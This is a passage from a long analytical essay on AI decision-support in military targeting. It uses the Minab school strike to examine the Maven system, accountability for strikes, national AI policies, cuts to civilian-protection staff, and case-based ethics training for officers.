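The inquiry's findings have apparently not been published. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that investigators had interviewed service members but that the results had not been released. They were still unreleased on 21 September, and Airwars's page, updated on 8 October, listed no American position later than June's. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month in 2021 to admit that it had killed ten civilians in Kabul.

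The two accounts are compatible, since some people can write a false label and others can then trust software too much when they act on it. Neither account explains what the software did with this building. Lawmakers asked the defense secretary in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams. No confirmed answer is public. "Overreliance" might mean that officers accepted an AI's ranking without question, that they assumed the system had checked the dates, or that the staff had become too small to work without it.

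There is a strong case that the process would have failed without AI. The false entry was older than Maven, and the analyst's note could have been lost without AI. The Los Angeles Times found that American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites the Kabul strike, a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility, and a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan. An international relations scholar at Georgia Tech and former naval intelligence officer similarly argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them.

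But a false entry harms nobody until someone acts on it, and here the software may have made a difference. Airwars found that the opening days of the war hit more sites than the start of any recent US or Israeli campaign, including the one in Gaza. With fewer targets, planners might never have got as far down the list as a small base whose work, according to Forensic Architecture, was probably administrative. Or they might have reached it in the second week, after somebody had looked at a new picture. Crootof, who puts the main blame on the Pentagon's process, also argues that AI turns bad data into bad results at unprecedented speed and scale. (Her example of the Vincennes is weaker than it looks, because the crew, not the Aegis system, misidentified the plane.)

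On the present evidence, the old database entry was enough to put the school at risk in any war with Iran. AI probably made it more likely that the missile would hit on the first morning, before anyone had rechecked the target. This second judgement is based on the number of strikes and one report about an unpublished inquiry, and the inquiry's findings could overturn it if they are published.

### Using AI to catch the errors

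Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson from Minab and want more AI. The Los Angeles Times reported their proposal for software that would compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Albergotti thinks a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have prevented the strike. The Pentagon announced a new programme of AI agents after the report appeared.

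A rough calculation supports using software to cross-check targets. If one in 200 of the 13,000 targets in Iran was wrong, there were 65 wrong targets. A cross-check that caught nine in ten of these, and wrongly flagged one in 20 sound targets, would flag about 705 targets over the 38 days, or around 19 a day. Two or three analysts could spend an hour on each, and the software would miss only six or seven wrong targets. Spending an hour on all 13,000 would take about 43 analysts working eight-hour days.

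The cross-check has to use sources that the original label did not. A language model that summarised the old database file would have repeated the label "naval facility". An enemy could also register a false school at the address of an arms depot, so a flag should lead to a new review of the site, not automatic removal from the target list.

The harder problem is that the software had reportedly been issuing warnings already. Another warning would probably also go unheeded in a headquarters that was short of time, unless the force barred attacks on any flagged target until a named person had cleared it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, supports using AI in war, but he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Part of the remedy, which needs no AI, is to connect the tool that held the analyst's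 note to the database that held the target.

### When a person approves every target

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing appears to be the one listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, where the witnesses included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Those two organisations campaign for tighter limits on military AI, so their concern is expected. But Crootof also rejects the idea that a human in the loop solves the problem, and the former officials who told O'Connor that people may be unable to keep up thought the software had largely worked as intended.

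The Gaza and Minab cases both support what the witnesses said, for different reasons. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name had too little time to find an error. The reviewers of the Minab target may have had more time, but their file contained nothing that contradicted the label. A signature from either would have satisfied a rule that a person must approve every strike. Human Rights Watch argued in March that no targeting decision should be based solely on an AI-generated recommendation, and the same ought to apply to recommendations from a database that nobody has updated for years.

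A brigadier with 200 recommendations and a staff of ten can't examine each one as closely as the workshop. But the staff can sort the list in a few minutes by the date of the latest picture and by how many people would be inside if the label were wrong. Buildings that are full by day and have only old pictures go to the analysts first. Any that the analysts don't reach stay off the day's strike list, and the aircraft go to targets that somebody has checked.

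## Who answers for the decision, and what makes refusal possible

An officer may have to answer for either striking an unchecked building or leaving it off the strike list. The building may turn out to have been a workshop, or rockets from it may later kill soldiers. The consequences for the officer depend on who is judging, because criminal courts, the officer's own service and people making ordinary moral judgements apply different tests.

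### Crime, discipline and moral blame

Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they "knew, or had reason to know" of them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the offenders. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) calls this indirect command responsibility. Commanders are also directly responsible for their own acts. Software isn't a subordinate that can commit a crime, so if the brigadier orders a strike because of a score, the order is the brigadier's own act.

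A crime of that kind is hard to prove after an honest mistake, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. A brigadier who sincerely took the workshop for a rocket store would probably not be guilty under the statute of intentionally attacking civilians, even if the belief was careless, though lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can be enough to convict. A strike that no reasonable commander would have ordered can therefore break the law of war without being a war crime.

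West's test sounds stricter. If a war crime results, commanders are liable unless they reasonably understood how the system works, used it as intended and within the law, and met the duties of command if it malfunctioned or a subordinate misused it. The brigadier would struggle to show that understanding, but the test still applies only if there was a war crime. West also argues that the law prohibits relying on a system that judges targets worse than the available staff, and that a commander who does so is liable even if no civilian is hurt.

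Accountability within the service covers far more. Armed forces hold commanders responsible for nearly everything their units do, including training, organisation, discipline and welfare, and can remove a commander without proving a crime. In 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for over an hour. Military investigators blamed a series of human and system errors. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, because it found that none of them had meant to hit a hospital.

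Moral blame depends less on the outcome. Suppose two brigadiers each bomb a building on a 90% estimate that it holds rockets, without first sending an available drone to check, and only one building does. The brigadier who bombed the building without rockets will face the inquiry, but both took the same risk with other people's lives. A third brigadier who made every feasible check and was still fooled by a clever enemy may deserve no blame, though most people would expect that brigadier to feel some debt to the victims' families.

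### Errors that nobody could foresee

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour if they can control and foresee it. A machine that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee, so blaming either seems unfair. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons. He held that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for its deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

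With a decision-support system, a person approves each strike. This may not close the gap, because an officer who can't tell a good label from a bad one has less control than the approval suggests.

West thinks people exaggerate the problem. With any weapon, civilians can die without anyone being criminally liable, though critics often assume that someone should be. The better question is whether AI makes it harder to hold people liable. Many people build and operate every complex weapon, and investigators can pursue a negligent programmer as well as a negligent commander.

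Some failures would still be nobody's fault. West uses the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes's distinction between malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, and errors, which are unforeseeable software failures, such as a missile that cannot adapt to the battlefield and hits the wrong target. AI makes errors more likely. Neither kind of failure makes an individual criminally liable, but the state is still responsible for unlawful attacks that result from errors. The acts of its armed forces count as its own, even if they exceeded their instructions. The state must stop the conduct, offer appropriate guarantees against repetition and make full reparation.

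This gives victims someone to claim against, but it may still leave no individual to answer for the decision. It also achieves little when a state won't admit what happened, as the families in Minab have found.

The gap looks smaller if we distinguish between foreseeing a particular mistake and foreseeing the rate of mistakes. If a force acts on 1,000 labels that are right 90% of the time, anyone who has read the test results should expect about 100 errors, though nobody can know beforehand which labels are wrong. Whoever accepted that rate took a known risk and can fairly be asked to defend it. If nobody tested the system, the people who put it into service have to defend using it untested. That leaves the failures that sensible testing would have missed, which also occur with ordinary weapons.

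### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described an opposite danger, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

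This could happen to the brigadier. Suppose the contractor never tested the system on buildings in towns, a designer left the date of the last photograph off the screen, and a superior allowed one minute per target. Only the brigadier's name is on the approval, so an inquiry that asks who approved the strike will quickly identify the brigadier and may not look much further.

The same accident can justify both fears if the officer gets more blame than is fair and everyone else gets less. The usual remedy is to divide responsibility according to what each party could control. The brigadier answers for whether the drone flew and what questions the staff asked. The developer answers for testing the system and disclosing its known failures. The institution answers for buying the system, training people to use it and giving them time to check its output. Legal scholar Peter Margulies's "dynamic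 diligence" would also require the institution to monitor the system continuously, test it regularly, review its performance after operations and keep the ability to shut it down.

When people share responsibility in this way, one person's fault doesn't reduce another's. A brigadier who ignored an available drone is no less at fault because a contractor also hid a bad test result.

The weakness is that when thirty people each answer for a small part, each can blame the others. Private companies make this worse. Human Rights Watch notes that the way forces license and contract for these systems creates new difficulties for accountability. A company's engineers are outside the chain of command, so a force that wants their test results or the system's logs after a bad strike should write that access into the contract.

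### Declining advice and refusing an order

A recommendation from software has no authority. A brigadier who rejects one is not disobeying anyone and needs no special legal grounds, although the decision may still be a bad one.

Refusing a superior's order is much more dangerous than declining an AI recommendation. The US Manual for Courts-Martial allows a court to infer that an order was lawful, and subordinates disobey at their own peril. The inference does not extend to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, obeying orders is a defence to a war crime only if the person had a legal obligation to obey, didn't know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An officer who receives an order that is unlawful but not obviously so therefore takes a legal risk whether they obey or refuse.

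Suppose a divisional commander orders the brigadier to strike the building at once. If the superior knows that the drone has already filmed mechanics at work and no sign of rockets, the brigadier must refuse. If the drone hasn't flown, the case is less clear, because the superior may have evidence that the brigadier lacks. The brigadier can ask about that evidence, report the doubt, request 40 minutes and suggest that the two headquarters' lawyers talk. None of this is disobedience, and a sensible superior would usually welcome it. If the superior offers no new evidence and still insists, the order does not release the brigadier from the duty to verify the target. West is right that a disciplined soldier will not comply with an unlawful order, but this principle doesn't help anyone recognise one.

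Without anyone noticing, a headquarters can also take away its officers' freedom to decline. It might order them to strike every building that scores 90% or more, which turns the software's advice into a standing order. Or it might require a written justification for each rejection while an approval takes one click. Officers could then still reject a recommendation, but a tired one would probably approve it.

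### Blame for acting and for holding back

Armed forces sometimes reward officers for acting, even though the usual leniency towards harmful inaction should make them hesitant. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had not fired back, and the Navy relieved its captain of command and reprimanded him. Fourteen months later the captain of the Vincennes did fire, kept his command and later received a medal for his time in it.

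Any officer who knew of both cases could reasonably conclude that shooting at a harmless aircraft was safer for a career than letting a hostile one come close. Two cases don't establish a pattern, though, and the second captain had acted on false reports from his crew. The pressure for an inquiry also depends on who died. Soldiers have families and legislators at home who will demand one, while the mechanics' families may have no way to reach the brigadier's headquarters.

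A recorded recommendation adds to the pressure to strike. If the brigadier declines and the rockets kill soldiers, investigators will find a warning on file, scored at 90%, that the brigadier rejected. If the brigadier strikes and kills mechanics, he or she can cite the same score as part of the excuse. An officer who expects to be blamed for the system's mistakes may instead decline anything doubtful. A force could weaken both incentives by reviewing a sample of all decisions, including refusals and strikes that went well, and judging each on what the officer could have known at the time.

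### What an officer needs in order to stop

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. A lawyer can tell the brigadier that the drone flight is probably legally required, which helps if a superior complains about the delay. The commander still decides, and lawyers can assess only the facts they are given, so one who is told only "rocket store, 90%" may well see no problem.

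Civilian-harm specialists can supply some of the missing facts. In the American programme, they mapped where civilians lived and moved before an operation. They also checked and updated the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Critics of the programme told ProPublica that the law and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. That could happen if specialists had to approve every strike, but it seems less likely if they do their work beforehand, because a brigadier whose staff already knew about the workshop could decide faster.

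Somebody also has to be able to stop an attack that has begun. The drone's crew will see the mechanics before the brigadier does, and if the crew's warning has to pass through three people, the bomb may land first. A force can let anyone involved in a strike pause it, and let the commander decide whether to cancel or resume. Some pauses will be mistaken and some targets will escape, so the rule suits a fixed building better than a launcher about to fire.

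Recording the reasons for a decision needn't take more than a minute. The brigadier might write: "Label from software, no reasons given. Last picture three weeks old. Drone sent 12.05. Strike only if it films rockets." If the rockets later kill someone, the note shows what the brigadier knew and tried to find out. Hundreds of these notes could also reveal that the system often mislabels workshops. Officers may write defensively if they think a prosecutor will read their notes, but even a defensive note is more useful than none.

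Protection from reprisal is the hardest to provide. US law forbids retaliation against service members who report violations of law to Congress or an inspector general. It doesn't protect someone who refuses an order that a court later finds lawful, and it can do little for someone who is passed over for promotion. The Trump administration has also fired inspectors general, who would receive such reports. In early 2025, Wes Bryant, a senior adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, criticised cuts to its work in two newspapers. The Pentagon put him on leave, with his security clearance at risk, and he resigned that September. His case differs from that of an officer who declines a target, because he was a civilian and had gone to the press, but colleagues considering their own objections would have noticed what happened to him.

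### National policies

By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding document that the United States developed. It asks states to ensure that their personnel use AI with "appropriate care", that defence staff can audit a system's methods and data, and that people who approve its use understand its limits and the risk of automation bias. Human Rights Watch objects that the vague language of "responsibility" in such documents may obscure duties that states already have. The audit provision would help the brigadier most, because staff could then examine the methods and data behind the score.

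Britain's detailed policy is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In response, 17 defence organisations, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers set up governance and training, create routes for raising concerns, and submit annual statements with evidence that others can audit. They do not test or certify systems or direct their use in operations. Such an officer could be asked why the brigadier's system arrived without a known error rate, but would have no part in the decision about the building. The ministry describes its progress as "at a formative stage" and reports early success with more junior AI officers, who could pass on guidance and report incidents from within units.

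Australia comes closest to naming a person who answers for the decision. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025, released March 2026) requires an identifiable Accountable Officer at each stage of a system's life, from research to retirement. When the role passes to someone else, the outgoing officer must first record and explain the system's risks and limits, and the officers must document the transfer. The officer remains accountable for delegated tasks, and everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

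This addresses the crumple zone problem fairly directly, because the brigadier's name would not be the only one on file. But the Accountable Officer is typically someone who manages or sponsors the equipment, so the brigadier would still answer for the strike. The settings also require that people can trace how inputs relate to outputs. A bare score does not easily meet that requirement unless the staff can find the reasons elsewhere.

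Officers in a coalition may receive advice from an ally's software, which the ally tested under its own rules. Australia's partners use three different policy formulas, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The site also offers units five draft procedures as a starting point, because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but still does not cover advisory software. Congress has considered going further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft of the annual defence bill, completed in June, that would require ways to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also require testing systems against realistic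 enemies, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House subcommittee's text covers software that develops targets or recommends attacks, which would include the brigadier's system.

These drafts had not become law, and they leave the central phrase vague. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't describe what human judgment would look like. Meanwhile, President Trump ordered the military in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). An internal Pentagon memo also set near-term deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous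 Warfare Command*, published on 2 December).

### Cuts to American lawyers and civilian-protection staff

About 200 people once worked on the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme. Former staff told ProPublica that by March 2026 roughly 90% of that work had ended and most commands had at most one adviser. Central Command cut its team from ten to one, then refilled a handful of posts to help with the war in Iran. Congress had written the Civilian Protection Center into law, so the department could not formally close it, but Bryant said it had no mission, mandate or budget.

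Senior commanders had not asked for the cuts. Hegseth had polled them beforehand on three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small central office, or abolish the programme. Nine commanders chose the first, according to The Advocate, and the heads of the nuclear and cyber commands declined all three. The nine votes are weak evidence that anyone wanted a 65% cut, because no option would have kept more people. Rose and Allam (2026) broke the story in August in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, and reported that a partial restoration was possible.

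In May the Defense Department's inspector general described the civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive". Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told The Intercept (2026) that the report showed the department was breaking the law and its own policies. The inspector general's office is the department's own watchdog, whereas Hunke's organisation campaigns on the issue and the ten lawmakers who complained to Hegseth were all Democrats. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department has also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. The assistant may well process reports faster, but it can't call a senior officer and argue for a delay.

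Earlier, about a month after taking office in 2025, Hegseth dismissed the services' top lawyers, and he has called military lawyers "roadblocks". A brigade would still have its own lawyer close at hand. Nobody appears to have measured whether such lawyers now object less often, but their careers depend on superiors who watched those dismissals. A brigadier who wants frank advice may have to ask for it explicitly.

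## How ethics case studies are used in officer training

In an ethics case study, officers work through a real or invented situation, so they can practise making a decision and discussing it with a superior without endangering anyone. An officer who has never told a superior that a strike must wait may do it badly the first time. Many armed forces use case studies, but few researchers have tested whether they change what officers later do.

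### What officers practise

Officers have to notice a moral question before they can weigh it. Katsarov and Christen, in *Promoting the moral sensitivity of police and military personnel*, call this ability moral sensitivity and argue that "blinders" can lead people to ignore the moral side of a decision. A brigadier who reads "rocket store" and starts comparing aircraft hasn't thought of the mechanics at all, which is different from judging their lives unimportant. If an instructor opens the class by announcing an ethical dilemma about a workshop, the officers don't have to notice it themselves.

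Officers also practise deciding quickly. An article on The Cove describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to act on an AI recommendation and cannot fully audit it. That is too little time to work through six ethical lenses, but an officer who is used to asking how old the photograph is can do so in five seconds.

Giving reasons in front of peers is harder than it sounds. An officer who would strike because "the system is usually right" has to answer the colleague who asks how anyone knows that. Discussing a case also gives officers practice in objecting, which is a separate skill from seeing the problem. In a Norwegian exercise reported in 2001, instructors kept 44 cadets awake for five days and then ordered them to fire on a camp where the targets were supposed to be lifelike dummies. The targets were living people who moved about in plain view, and the instructors had secretly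 disabled the rifles. Twenty-six cadets tried to fire. Of the 18 who held back, 16 had noticed that the targets were alive, but only one tried to warn the others.

### Seminars, vignettes, wargames and field exercises

A seminar gives a group time to examine one case closely. American cadets study a lesson called *Ordinary Soldiers*, about a German battalion commander in occupied Belarus. In October 1941 he ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. One obeyed at once and one refused. The third waited until the order arrived in writing, then had his first sergeant carry it out while he did paperwork. The class should have no doubt about who was right, so it can discuss how the third commander came to pass on an order he apparently knew was wrong. His example is a useful warning to the brigadier that asking for confirmation can be a way of putting off a refusal.

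Officers like this format. In a 2001 survey of 188 officers at the US Army's staff college, 78% rated discussions and seminars as effective ways to teach the law of war. PowerPoint, which most of them had been taught with, was rated effective by 28%. The survey recorded opinions and didn't measure what the officers had learned. Instructors can find ready-made material in the *Defence Ethics Toolkit* from DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces. It contains anonymised real cases with tasks and discussion prompts, on subjects including nepotism and abuse of authority.

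A vignette is a case short enough to fit between other duties. A unit can read one in two minutes, argue about it for ten, and then hold an after-action review, in which people go over what they decided and what they would change. But a case this short may leave out evidence, such as a photograph, and officers then can't practise asking how old that evidence is.

In a wargame, choices have consequences over several turns, so an officer who delays may find that the enemy has moved the rockets. The US Army's staff college ran a wargame with AI in November 2025. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports that the AI increased throughput and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. It recommends making AI-based wargames the default in the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year. Neither benefit is a measure of ethical judgement,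 and staff who get used to producing plans faster may also check them less.

*Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes how generative AI can now write the scenario, play the other characters and criticise the officer's answer. This would save instructors a lot of work. But officers who practise with an AI critic may learn to give the answers it rewards, and so defer to AI during exercises meant to teach them when not to.

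Field exercises add stresses that the other formats mostly lack, such as exhaustion, noise and fear. But they are expensive, and a week-long exercise may give an officer only one or two decisions worth discussing.

### The King's College London case

*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a published case from the King's Centre for Military Ethics, covers nearly the same subject as the brigadier's case. In it, a project team wants a system that recommends strategic and tactical decisions to commanders, and the team answers five questions about the system.

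1. What is the system for?
2. Where did the ethical risk assessment start?
3. What did the team find out?
4. What did it do about it?
5. How will it manage the risks in the longer term?

The system is meant to give faster recommendations, free several staff officers for other work and make a forward headquarters smaller. The team starts from the risk toolkit that accompanies JSP 936, the British policy on dependable AI, and uses it to list everyone the system might affect, including civilians. It imagines the best and worst outcomes. In the worst, a commander launches an urgent strike that the system recommended, but the data about civilian movements are wrong. The strike causes excessive casualties and misses its military objective. The team has to ask whether the commander or the developers should answer for the deaths.

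Most of the remedies concern the system's design. It should draw attention to uncertainty, give a clear rationale, offer alternative courses of action and quantify the risks. It should also encourage commanders to pause where they can. Developers should test it thoroughly on representative data, and independent assessors should help monitor it once it is in use. The armed force is responsible for training and guidelines, while commanders remain ultimately accountable for their actions.

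A class could usefully criticize one of these remedies, the human safeguard that the case proposes for every decision involving high civilian risk. In the worst case, the data about civilians are wrong. If they show an empty street when people are there, the system will rate the risk as low and may never trigger the safeguard. The figures on the commander's screen would be wrong for the same reason. A safer trigger would depend on something the faulty data cannot hide, such as the age of the last observation. The class might also ask whether a headquarters that has given up several staff officers still has anyone free to make the extra checks.

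King's made this tool with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research agency, for teams that develop AI for the ministry. A disclaimer warns that it is not designed for use outside that context. King's Centre for Military Ethics' *UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*, the introduction to the toolkit, explains that many of the technical experts who build military AI have never formally studied ethics. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), a senior official thought the tool might also be useful to the ministry's own leaders. The panel agreed that nobody should use the cards as a box-ticking exercise.

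The toolkit grew out of an earlier product for service personnel, a pack of playing cards with an ethical question on each. The questions include what a soldier should do about an order that seems unjust, and whether a leader may humiliate one person to motivate the rest (King's College London, 2017). A code on the card links to further material. Soldiers can use the pack in barracks without an instructor, and the questions have no printed answers to memorise.

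King's College London's *Saving Lives thorough Military Ethics Education*, a submission to a national assessment of research, reports that more than 5,000 packs of the cards had been distributed by 2020. The digital version is now available in 12 languages. The submission also makes large claims for King's ethics teaching, including that it has saved lives, but supports them mainly with testimonials and feedback forms. Of 461 officers at Colombia's war college, 96.3% said their ethics training had helped their professional lives and 94.9% their family lives. Such high figures on both questions suggest that the officers liked the course, but they are weak evidence of how anyone behaved on operations.

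The AI case's questions are for people who can still change the software, unlike the question on a card, which is for the person who has to act. The brigadier can't redesign the screen at noon, so an instructor could adapt the case for officers by replacing the fourth question with "What will you do in the next 40 minutes with the screen you have?"

### Blanding's vignettes and CSET's qualifications

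Blanding, who teaches at the US Army's staff college, thinks annual compliance training and occasional talks leave leaders unprepared for hard choices. His 2025 proposal would make cases part of a unit's routine. Leaders would present short vignettes in which two right courses of action conflict, related to problems the unit has or expects. The unit would then hold an after-action review focused on ethics, covering both immediate and indirect effects, and change its standing procedures if needed. Leaders would appoint devil's advocates in advance. They would also discuss their own dilemmas and explain their choices.

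Changing the procedures is probably the most valuable step. If a review shows that nobody asked for the date of the photograph, the unit can add a line for it to the target form, which will help even officers who missed the class. The emphasis on two right courses suits the brigadier's case less well, because much of that decision depends on whether a label is true. A vignette that states as fact that the building holds rockets would leave out the hardest part. Subordinates who hear the leader's own example first may also just repeat it. Blanding proposes these steps but reports no trial of them.

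CSET's 2025 report on AI for military decision-making focuses on the people who operate the software. It recommends that they learn what a system can and cannot do, experiment first where mistakes are harmless, and then complete classroom and practical training. Operators of systems used in lethal decisions should also pass an exam suited to their role before their unit commander formally qualifies them. CSET recommends that forces certify whole units as well, and repeat the assessment often because conditions keep changing.

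An examination can test whether officers know facts, such as how often the system mislabels buildings in towns, but a case study is better suited to the question of what to do about those errors. An officer who knows the error rate could still approve a strike because a superior is waiting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend training commanders and technical staff as well as operators, which seems right, since a qualified operator's doubts are of little use to a commander who doesn't know to ask about them. Many people would need this training. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that every American combatant command had licences for the Maven Smart System by early 2026.

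### A 90-minute session on the brigadier's decision

Combes (2025), in *Educating Tomorrow's Leaders*, describes military teachers preparing officers for tools the teachers cannot access and doctrine that nobody has yet written down. The brigadier's case needs only paper, so instructors without the software can still use it with a group of about ten in any classroom.

One officer plays the brigadier. Others play the intelligence officer, the military lawyer, the drone liaison officer and an operations officer who wants to keep the day's strikes on schedule. The facilitator plays the divisional commander and holds the facts the group hasn't yet received. Everyone, including those without a speaking part, votes on paper as if they were the brigadier.

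| Minutes | What the facilitator releases | What the officers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Roles, a picture of a roof and two lorries, and a report of rockets somewhere in the district | Read |
| 10–20 | Nothing new | Write down what the building might be, how likely it is to be a rocket store, and a choice among the four options |
| 20–30 | The recommendation: strike a rocket store, 90%, no reasons | Revise the estimate and vote again |
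| 30–50 | Further facts, at first only to officers who ask for them | Advise the brigadier, then vote again |
| 50–52 | A call from the divisional commander, who wants an answer in 90 seconds | The brigadier decides aloud and the others vote |
| 52–60 | The drone's pictures: a long crate, a man in overalls and some bicycles | Vote for the last time |
| 60–90 | Nothing new | Debrief |

The opening papers should not mention a workshop, so that the facilitator can see who thinks of a civilian use before anyone suggests it. The written estimate at minute 10 gives each officer a record of what they believed before seeing the score, which is hard to reconstruct honestly afterwards.

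The facilitator holds back four facts at first. The picture is three weeks old, a drone could arrive in 40 minutes, the building would be full of people by day if it were a workshop, and in tests, only 70% of the labels the system gave to buildings in towns with 90% confidence were right. The facilitator notes which of these facts the officers ask for, then releases the rest at minute 45 so that everyone votes on the same information. If the brigadier orders a strike at minute 52, the drone's pictures arrive while the aircraft is on its way, and the last vote is on whether to call off the strike.

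In the debrief, the most junior officer speaks first and the divisional commander last. The group starts with the estimates. If the average rose from 55% before the recommendation to 88% after it, and nobody had yet asked how the system performed in tests, the group made a large change because of a number it knew nothing about. With the values from the earlier calculation, a 70% chance of a rocket store makes striking now worth −11 and sending the drone about +3.8. An officer who still wants to strike may dispute those values but should be able to say which one is wrong.

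Two officers with the same estimate may still vote differently. *Identifying Moral Perspective Preferences in National Security Professionals* (Shanks Kaurin, Baker and Perry, 2025) presents a 12-item teaching tool that shows whether a student leans towards duties, consequences or virtues. Officers could complete it beforehand and use the results to understand why they disagree, as long as nobody treats their own result as settling the argument.

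The facilitator should not reveal at the end what the building was. The officers will want to know, and some will be annoyed not to be told. But if they learn it was a workshop, those who voted to decline will feel vindicated, even if their reasons were poor.

### Marking the reasoning

The session has no single correct vote, but some votes are wrong. An officer who strikes at minute 52 while the drone is available, with no urgent military reason, has very probably chosen an unlawful attack, and polished reasoning shouldn't rescue that answer. Among the lawful choices, an instructor can mark the written reasons with questions like these:

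- Did the officer separate what somebody saw from what somebody concluded?
- Did the officer name a plausible alternative to the label?
- Did the officer say who would be harmed if the choice turned out to be mistaken?
- Did the officer say what evidence would change the decision?
- Does the choice follow from the reasons?

An officer who declines and one who sends the drone could both get full marks, but one who sends it because "that is what the course wants" would get very few.

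Two instructors should mark each answer before the debrief, without knowing each other's marks. If each passes 80% of answers, they will agree 68% of the time by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement on 70% of the answers would then be little better than chance, and they would need to rewrite the questions.

The instructor can test for consistency by presenting a second version of the case with one detail changed that ought not to matter. For instance, the label might now come from a human analyst with the same record as the AI. An officer whose vote changes should be able to explain why.

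### Evidence that ethics training works

The most careful test of case-based training comes from the Swiss armed forces. Seiler and colleagues (2011) gave 46 officers a five-day course at the Swiss Military Academy and compared them with 86 captains and majors on other courses. For each of six dilemmas from Swiss missions, the officers wrote their own answers to a set of questions, discussed them in small groups, agreed on a group answer and presented it to the other groups. Before and after the course, they wrote essays on two dilemmas, different ones each time, and independent raters scored the essays.

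The trained officers improved significantly in what they considered and in how they worked through the problem. Six months later, the 20 who took another test still scored above their starting level in moral awareness and method, though below their level at the end of the course.

This was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers did not assign officers to the groups at random. The comparison officers were about three years older and on different courses. Fewer than half of the trained officers took the later test, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic. Officers could also score well on the essays by using the kind of structured analysis the course had taught. The study therefore shows that officers can learn a method and keep much of it for six months, but not that they would use it when a superior is on the telephone.

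*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) came closer to examining real conduct. In the winter of 2007–08, an American division in Iraq gave all its soldiers 60 to 90 minutes of training built around clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Leaders taught their immediate subordinates, who then taught theirs, using a script and examples from their own operations. The researchers compared anonymous surveys of two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. One sample of 397 answered before the training, and the other, of 421, about three months after it.

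| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Met an ethical situation and didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Insulted or cursed civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Said their unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |

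Only the changes in hitting civilians and in modifying the rules were small enough to be due to chance. The result is impressive for an hour and a half of training. Warner and colleagues credit it more to the leaders' discussions than to the films.

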